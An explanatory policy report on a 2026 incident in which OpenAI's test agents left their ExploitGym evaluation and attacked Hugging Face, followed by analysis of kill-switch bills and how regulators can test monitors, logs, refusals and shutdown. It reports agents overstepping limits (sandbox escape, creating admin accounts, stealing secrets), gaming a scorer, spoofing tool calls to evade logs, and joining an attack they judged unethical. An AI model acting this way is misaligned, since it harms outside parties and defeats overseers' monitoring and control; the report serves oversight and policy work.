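In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies kept logs, ran monitors and could cut off access, so the incident is a useful test of how these controls work together. It is also unusually well documented, although most of the accounts come from the two companies.

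The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work without contact with one another or the internet. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

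### Warnings before the attack

In May, the agents began leaving one another messages on a server that OpenAI had set up for installing software. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. After another alert the next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.

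OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of incident response understood how significant the message board was. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring worked on 27 June, because the alert came the day after agents first gained administrator access and staff correctly identified the source. But OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to stop the run.

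### The attack and who noticed it first

The most independent account of the attack is by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

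OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert at OpenAI during those three days. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real problems from daily noise in security signals.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but that Hugging Face had not connected them or given them a high enough priority. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

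The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face cut their network access on 13 July.

That cut ended the attack, but Hugging Face's response deserves only part of the credit because the attack had already shrunk. A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator identified by Wijk and colleagues, who do not know why the runs ended. The number of actions that Hugging Face recovered fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on the last day.

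### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model or company was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym as well. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and the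 same outside account.

Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack and four from its disclosure. It depended on two companies discovering that they held the same stolen credentials, and no agent identifier was involved.

### How long the stop took

OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage services and created a new administrator account.

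On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, but it had overlooked one version, which it shut down ten days after the alert. Hugging Face could end the agents' access to its systems much sooner because it did not have to find every copy of the model.

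### What the logs could not settle

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from their logs on a code sandbox they had used, according to its explanation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It was fortunate that these logs survived, because an agent in control of a machine may be able to delete its logs. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face used language models to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

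At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Some of the gaps arose when the agents' workspaces reset and wiped recent records. At least 96 transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the spoofing they found was small in scale, and they saw no successful deletion of messages.

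However, they could not rule out deletion, because agents had administrator rights over the server by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means different records. Its statement appears in a discussion of the models' training, and the transcripts come from the July tests. A regulator investigating such an incident should ask which log the company treats as authoritative and which accounts can write to it.

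### What is established and what is inferred

The dates of the attack and the link to OpenAI are well established because Hugging Face and OpenAI had different interests and their evidence matched. The figures for messages and agents are based on data that OpenAI supplied, but outsiders checked them.

Accounts of the agents' purpose are inferences. Hugging Face and OpenAI first concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works.

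OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards have the least support. Wijk and colleagues did not assess these safeguards, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, because the agreed scope excluded them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the text discloses any other removal important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the review to a single week. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later, so they could say little about the earlier warnings.

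The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material because they had only six days on site and the transcripts were extremely long. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

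METR itself wants investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents. Compulsory access would be better, because a company that can choose what investigators examine can leave out its own worst decisions.

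### Other cases in 2026

Four shorter cases show different kinds of delay.

On 18 June an agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

Outside researchers attributed a set of packages on RubyGems, a public library of software, to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's report mentions a Ruby package that its agents uploaded to an unnamed outside service on 13 July. This makes the attribution more plausible but does not confirm it, because that upload may be unrelated to the RubyGems packages.

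The UK's AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%) in July. These were cybersecurity tests, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary agents. It is still useful because, unlike a report of a single incident, it includes the number of runs without a problem.

| Case | Time to detection | Who detected it | Time to attribution | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
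| Attack on Hugging Face | At most about 2½ days | Hugging Face | 9 days | Logs; cutting network access | Connected alerts; a way to identify the agents |
| Activity in OpenAI's own network from 9 July | 10 days | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Under 6 hours after the alert | The alert of 19 July | Earlier detection; an automatic stop |
| Medicare portal | Government told after 84 days | — | — | — | Prompt notice to the government |
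| Anthropic's tests | Disclosed up to four months later | — | — | — | Correctly configured tests |
| RubyGems packages | — | — | Outside researchers made the attribution | Outside scrutiny | An identifier that could confirm it |
| AISI's tests | — | — | Not an issue: AISI's own runs | A count across all runs | Limits that kept agents within the test |

The delays in the table are not all comparable. The 84 days in the Medicare case end when someone told the government, but the agent's operator may have known much earlier. If an agent reads a hospital's patient records, the hospital cannot warn its patients until someone tells it. A regulator should ask for separate dates for the first harmful action, its detection, and the notice to those affected.

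### Whether better controls would have shortened the incident

A signed identifier would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials and sent much of their traffic through outside services, so their requests would have arrived without OpenAI's signature. A glove supplier would have the same difficulty identifying a hospital agent that had stolen another customer's password.

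A known emergency contact at each AI company might have helped more. Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face had recognised the name on 13 July and called OpenAI, staff could have started looking for the agents six days before the 19 July alert. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by 13 July, so the call would have shortened only the agents' time inside OpenAI's network.

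Sharing a small part of the logs could have helped Hugging Face before the attack. On 10 July an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board. If OpenAI had scanned its servers for other companies' credentials and alerted Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have revoked those credentials before the attack began the next day. The agents might have found other credentials, so this may only have slowed them down. Even on 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, comparing stolen credentials might have saved three days. The companies could have compared hashes of the credentials without showing each other the rest of their logs.

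A tamper-evident log with its hashes stored outside OpenAI could have shown investigators whether agents had deleted earlier messages, though it would not have stopped the agents any sooner.

An automatic stop on 27 June would have ended that run two weeks before the attack. The on-call staff may have thought the alert unremarkable, since signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test. But a needless stop would have done little more than delay OpenAI's result, so even a modest chance of a real problem justified stopping the run.

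Stopping the run would not have been enough without a rule about restarting it. OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July but restarted its tests two days later without dealing with the message board. Agents were soon back on the internet. Staff should have had to explain how the agents had been working together before anyone could restart the tests.

An automatic stop would have had no alert to act on during the attack. OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, its new rule that staff must pause an activity when in doubt could have prevented the attack. The claim is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made this assessment itself, after it knew what to look for. An alert also might not have been enough, since staff received a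 good warning on 27 June and let the run continue.

Refusals did little to stop the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but took part anyway. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and scaffold of its commercial products can make such behaviour over 100 times less common. Wijk and colleagues also think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

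Stricter permissions would have helped at both companies. Many of OpenAI's test agents shared one credential for the software server, which let them write messages that others could read. At Hugging Face, a set-up error meant that one stolen credential gave administrator access to several groups of machines. A hospital can look for the same weaknesses by checking whether its sub-agents share a password and whether any account has more permissions than it needs.

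## Legal powers to order a shutdown

Last summer only OpenAI could decide to stop its agents, and on 27 June its staff let the run continue. Several proposed laws would let a government order such a stop, or at least require companies to be able to carry one out. The hospital would be safer if someone could halt a dangerous model that its provider was reluctant to switch off, but an order against the model behind the hospital's purchasing agent would leave clerks ordering gloves by phone.

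### The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US government has already caused two models to go offline, using a law meant for another purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes Anthropic as saying the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let them get the model to find security weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them.

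The order barred only foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and customers lost access for 19 days. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

An American hospital whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model even though the order was not aimed at it. A week's fallback stock of essential supplies would have run out 12 days before the model came back. A company can limit a shutdown to the targeted users only if it can tell them from the rest. Anthropic could easily have cut off one named customer because it has a list of accounts, but it had no list of its users' nationalities.

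### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July that would create a power designed for the purpose. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
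- It offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would probably cover the hospital's model provider, but it would not cover the hospital. It could also cover an agent provider that builds on another company's model, if that provider earns enough. It exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

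Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain four capabilities.

| Capability | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|
| Stop the model's inference | The purchasing agent gets no more text from the model, and neither does any other customer |
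| End users' access | The hospital can't reach the model, though the company might still run it |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Only the hospital's agent stops, or only agents that behave in a certain way |
| Shut the system down | The whole system ends for everyone |

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference, and it does not mention credentials, scheduled jobs or orders already sent. A program that the agent wrote last week could therefore keep buying gloves after the model provider had fully complied with a shutdown order.

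When writing the rules, the department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, but it does not have to adopt them.

The bill would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This is reasonable for a careful report but far too slow for an emergency, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. The bill does not require a quicker first notice, so the department would need to learn of an emergency some other way.

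### What could trigger an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
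- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Next Web describes the bar as high, "at least on paper", but only the second trigger sets a minimum amount of harm. The bill gives examples of lost control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own model weights without permission, but the definition is not limited to them. If hidden text on a supplier's page tricks the purchasing agent into buying 5,000 boxes of gloves, the agent is arguably pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the hospital intended.

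The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the gloves incident would not lead to a shutdown. The duty to report has no such limit. Read literally, it would require a large model provider to report every successful trick of this kind, and CISA could easily overlook a serious report among thousands of trivial ones.

### From the order to the appeal

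The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order.

1. **Compliance.** The company carries out the order. As soon as practicable, it also preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the operating data that running software collects), notifies users where it can, and confirms to the department that it has complied.
2. **Verification.** CISA checks the confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
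3. **Reconsideration.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
4. **Court review.** The company has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

A company that used all of its 48 hours could wait seven days for the Secretary's answer. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a company that lost its appeal could not tell its customers when the service would return.

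CISA's duty to verify compliance is one of the bill's best features, because a company may overlook a copy of a model, as OpenAI did in July. But the duty applies only after an emergency order. The bill doesn't require testing the switch beforehand, whereas European trading firms must test their kill function every year.

Fines for violating the Act could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order provisions. A company that only just qualifies, with $500 million a year from the technology, takes in $20 million in about 15 days. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its model takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would cost it much less than a full shutdown. The Attorney General could also seek a court order against the company, which a very large company would probably take more seriously than the fine.

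The bill weakens its penalties considerably by excusing violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults and repair them. But it might also excuse a company whose switch failed in a real emergency because of a software error, if the company fixed the error within that time.

### Whether the Act would have covered the incidents behind it

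*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models. The bill probably would not have applied to either event.

In Anthropic's case, the government worried about what users could do with Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only if an incident "has occurred", so a dangerous capability is not enough. Tricking a model into helping with hacking does not obviously fit any of the four triggers, unless the hacking causes enough harm. The Commerce Department might therefore have had to use export law anyway.

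The Hugging Face case is harder to judge. The agents' conduct would easily qualify, since they pursued goals that OpenAI had not set and some of them disguised their commands. However, the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents were taking a test, and some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

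On one reading, the bill's emergency power would not cover the attack. OpenAI called the event part of an internal evaluation. ExploitGym was structured testing, so the exception covers whatever the agents did during it. Tom's Hardware takes this view and concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and the model was unreleased. The model also had no revenue in the previous calendar year.

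The bill can be read to include the incident. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and its production machines were not part of one. The unreleased model could still count as covered technology, because the definition depends on the cost of the computing and not on whether anyone outside the company can use the system. OpenAI could qualify as a covered company through its commercial products, and the Secretary could then issue an order about any of its systems that cost enough to develop.

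The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, because the public needs protection from tests that attack strangers. The bill's wording supports it less clearly. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, "other structured testing" could well include tests in an uncontrolled one. A court might accept either reading, and the company would have to obey the order while it waited for a ruling.

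CISA could fix the revenue test, which might otherwise exempt a new model until the year after its release, but it could not easily fix the exception for testing by itself. Roll Call reports that the agency would determine which companies, models and incidents are covered, yet the only definitions the bill expressly requires it to update are those of covered companies and covered technology. Congress would have to fix the exception, for example by limiting it to events that affect only systems whose owners agreed to the test.

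Even if the Act had applied, an order would have come too late to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. An order could still have made OpenAI preserve evidence and let CISA look for the version that OpenAI missed.

### Other ways to design the power

Two bills called the AI Emergency Button Act followed in September. Senator John Kennedy's version would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but would let the company decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the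 House bill on 24 September.

Kennedy's approach removes the risk that a government will misuse the power. But it would not have changed OpenAI's decision on 27 June, because the company could already stop the run.

The FRONTIER Act would go further than Lieu's bill in one respect. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would not have to wait for an incident. The power would also fit an unreleased model much better because it covers development.

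Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of fines at the highest rate in Lieu's bill.

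However, Article 93 is poorly suited to emergencies. It sets no deadline for compliance and does not require providers to maintain a working shutdown switch. It also applies to models on the market, so it probably could not have stopped an internal test like OpenAI's.

An earlier American bill, California's SB 1047, dealt with internal models more clearly. It would have barred developers of the most expensive models from starting training until they could carry out a "full shutdown" of the training itself and every copy of the model under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to Lieu's bill, which uses a similar threshold of $100 million in computing costs.

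| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Condition | Models used only inside the company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Disputed | In committee |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Probably outside it | Blocked from the fast track |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Probably included | A main sponsor is rewriting it |
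| Article 93, EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Probably outside it | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Included, even during training | Vetoed in 2024 |

### The case for a government power

The main argument for these powers is that a company loses revenue and customers as soon as it switches off its model, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it waits. In July, for instance, the attack damaged Hugging Face, but only OpenAI could stop the tests. A public authority can give more weight to the interests of people outside the company.

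A second argument is that a government will act in a crisis anyway, and a clear law is better than an improvised one. The export controls included no graduated steps designed for AI services and no duty to preserve evidence or notify users. Lieu's bill includes all three, though it leaves the graduated steps partly to CISA.

Supporters also argue that no law requires developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Respondents may well have said yes without hearing about the costs, so the poll is better evidence of concern about AI than of support for this bill.

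Organisations that use agents appear to be worse prepared than those that build them. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The American bills would do little about this because they are aimed at developers, so a hospital that uses agents would still have to build its own way to shut them down.

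### The case against it

**Political misuse.** Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who serves the president, would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the shutdown order and rule on the first appeal. The bill defines lost control so broadly that a hostile administration could probably find an incident at any large AI company it disliked.

The third capability is suspending any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The bill does not clearly require companies to use this capability when asked, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might not refuse. A newspaper or a campaign group could therefore lose access without any emergency order.

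As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress and lets a court review it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the department would get no direct access to companies' servers, so it could not switch off a model secretly. But the report and the court's decision would come after the shutdown. Orders should therefore expire after a few days unless a judge extends them, which would still let the government act at once in an emergency.

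**Disruption of critical services.** Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Both concerns are reasonable, but Lieu's bill covers only very large companies, and doctors would not have to build anything.

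The more serious danger is that a hospital could lose, without notice, a model it relies on. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. The company does not have to notify users until it receives the order. Before ordering a full shutdown, the Secretary should have to explain why a narrower measure would not work, and give hospitals time to switch to a fallback if the emergency allows it.

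A master switch would give attackers a single target. That risk is smaller under Lieu's bill, because each company would keep its own switch. Model providers can already switch off their own models, so the bill would add little to the risk.

A legal power to order shutdowns would add a new way to abuse a model's shutdown switch, since an attacker could forge an emergency order. An employee who receives one at 3 a.m., with a possible fine of $20 million a day, may not stop to check it. CISA's rules should require a signed order, a call back to a known number and approval by two people at the company. An attacker could also provoke a real incident in the hope that the government would shut down a rival's model, which is another reason to start with the narrowest measure.

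A shutdown order may not reach every copy of a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that no single button can turn off AI, because powerful systems run across many computers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" first. This is no reason to leave a model running on the servers its provider controls.

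The case for requiring large companies to maintain a working shutdown switch is stronger than the case for letting an official order its use, because the companies need the switch anyway. Letting an official order its use is also justified, because a company may wait too long, but Lieu's bill needs narrower triggers and a time limit on orders before Congress passes it.

### Prospects for the American bills

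No federal kill-switch bill had become law by early December 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill during the lame-duck session, which runs from the November election until the new Congress begins on 3 January. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

He would be in a better position to do so because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He also has some Republican support. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, backed a kill-switch requirement on 8 October. The Senate may be harder, since Paul has already blocked a bill that would have given the government less power than Lieu's.

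Public bodies can ask for a kill switch when they buy AI, without waiting for Congress. On 23 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered work on safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A hospital could require a kill switch in its contract with the agent provider, along with a yearly test of it.

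## How regulators can inspect and test the controls

Regulators have to find out whether each of the five controls works, because a company's description of a control may be out of date or false. A hospital that requires a kill switch in its contract has the same problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would have CISA verify a shutdown only after an emergency order, so CISA might not discover a fault until the shutdown was needed.

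Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the Act's high-risk duties into a list of checks. They separate process controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests, which measure what a system does. Their tests include "chaos engineering", which means deliberately introducing faults to see how a system copes. But they class all seven of their human oversight checks as process controls, including the check that an operator can take over at any time. They class their logging checks the same way. They regard the two kinds of evidence as complementary and do not claim that the list is complete. Even so, an inspector who followed it might approve a stop button based on its documentation, without testing it.

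A regulator can test each control by experiment instead, and most of the experiments need little help from the company.

### Identifiers: a website that the regulator runs

The regulator sets up a website that looks like a glove supplier's and opens an ordinary customer account with the agent provider. It then asks the agent to check 300 prices, each on a page with an unpublished address. A visit to one of these pages almost certainly comes from the agent or one of its sub-agents, so the regulator can count the visits without a valid signature. A real supplier can't do this because it doesn't know which unsigned visitors are agents.

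The regulator should also check whether valid signatures can be traced to their source. It can call the contact on the agent card and record how long a reply takes, and check that each sub-agent's token names the agent that started it. On some days, the website should slow down every visitor that identifies itself as an agent. Some providers have designed browser agents to get past anti-bot checks, and without the slowdown, an agent that signs its requests only when signing has no disadvantage would pass the test.

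### Logs: a comparison with other parties' records

To test the hospital's log, the regulator asks the suppliers and the bank for their records from the same month and matches them to the log by order number, amount and time.

| What the regulator finds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The supplier has an order that the log lacks | The agent bypassed the logging software, or someone deleted the entry |
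| The log has an order that the supplier lacks | The order failed, or the agent reported a false result |
| Both have the order, but the details differ | The software recorded it wrongly, or someone changed it later |

The regulator has to start from the outside records and look for each one in the log, because checking log entries against the supplier's records can reveal false entries but not missing ones. The bank's records are especially useful because they include payments to suppliers that the hospital did not know about. Actions without a payment are harder to check. If the agent posted patients' names on a public website, the regulator might not know which website to ask.

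According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), somebody has to bring such records together because different organisations hold them. The company that hosts a model usually has data on how much each customer uses it, the company that builds the application has data on what users do with it, and evidence of harm often turns up elsewhere. The paper argues that governments are best placed to connect these records, much as the US Food and Drug Administration links a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations.

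They also list privacy and commercial secrecy as obstacles. Both are serious if a government wants to read conversations, but much less serious here, because the regulator can match orders without seeing any of the agent's text.

### Monitors: planted events

The regulator plants harmless events that should be caught, and counts how many the monitor flags. For the purchasing agent, these could include a product page with hidden instructions, an order at three times last month's price, and four small orders that together exceed the daily limit. The orders go to the regulator's own website, which refunds the money and ships nothing.

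Suppose the regulator plants 200 events during a month of ordinary work, and the monitor flags 180. The catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The average can hide a serious fault. If 40 of the events were split orders and all 20 misses were among them, the monitor missed half of the split orders. The regulator should therefore publish a rate for each kind of event. It also needs the number of false alarms, as with refusals.

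The reviewers should not know which events the regulator planted, but one senior person at the hospital should know that a test is under way. The test should continue until someone holds the order or lets it through, because a test that stopped at the alert would have missed OpenAI's mistake of 27 June.

### Refusals: tests from ordinary accounts

To test refusals, the regulator needs accounts that the provider cannot recognise as the regulator's. The accounts should have different histories, because a provider may train its model to treat flagged users differently. The regulator should use each account to send both forbidden requests and lawful ones that look suspicious. It should send each request several times, since a model can respond differently to the same words.

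The forbidden orders also lead to the regulator's website, where an agent that complies does no harm. The website records what the agent did, whatever it wrote to the customer, so the regulator does not count an agent as safe if it bought the morphine and then apologised.

Providers may forbid such tests in their terms, and their software may close the testers' accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow established practice. A public authority that wants to open accounts under assumed names should have explicit legal power to do so.

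### Shutdown: an unannounced drill

Before the drill, the regulator gives the agent and its sub-agents a harmless task that makes each of them visit the regulator's website once a minute. It then orders a stop without warning and watches the visits. The results might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The regulator orders the stop |
| 10:04:10 | A manager presses the stop button |
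| 10:04:15 | The main agent makes its last visit |
| 10:11:30 | The last sub-agent makes its last visit |
| 06:00 the next day | The morning schedule starts a new agent, which visits the website |

The button stopped the main agent in five seconds, but the sub-agents kept running for more than 11 minutes after the order, and nobody had disabled the morning schedule.

The regulator has to watch the agent for longer than the usual gap between its actions, which here means at least a day. The regulator should also test whether the old tokens still work and ask for the list of half-finished tasks.

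A drill on a live agent could leave a ward without gloves, so the regulator could run it first on a copy of the agent that buys only from the regulator's website. Before the live drill, it could tell the hospital the month but not the day, so that the hospital has its fallback ready but still responds realistically.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the regulator runs 1,000 refusal tests and the agent refuses every time. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the regulator could have been lucky. If the agent fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

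(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the regulator can rule out failure rates above 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
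|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

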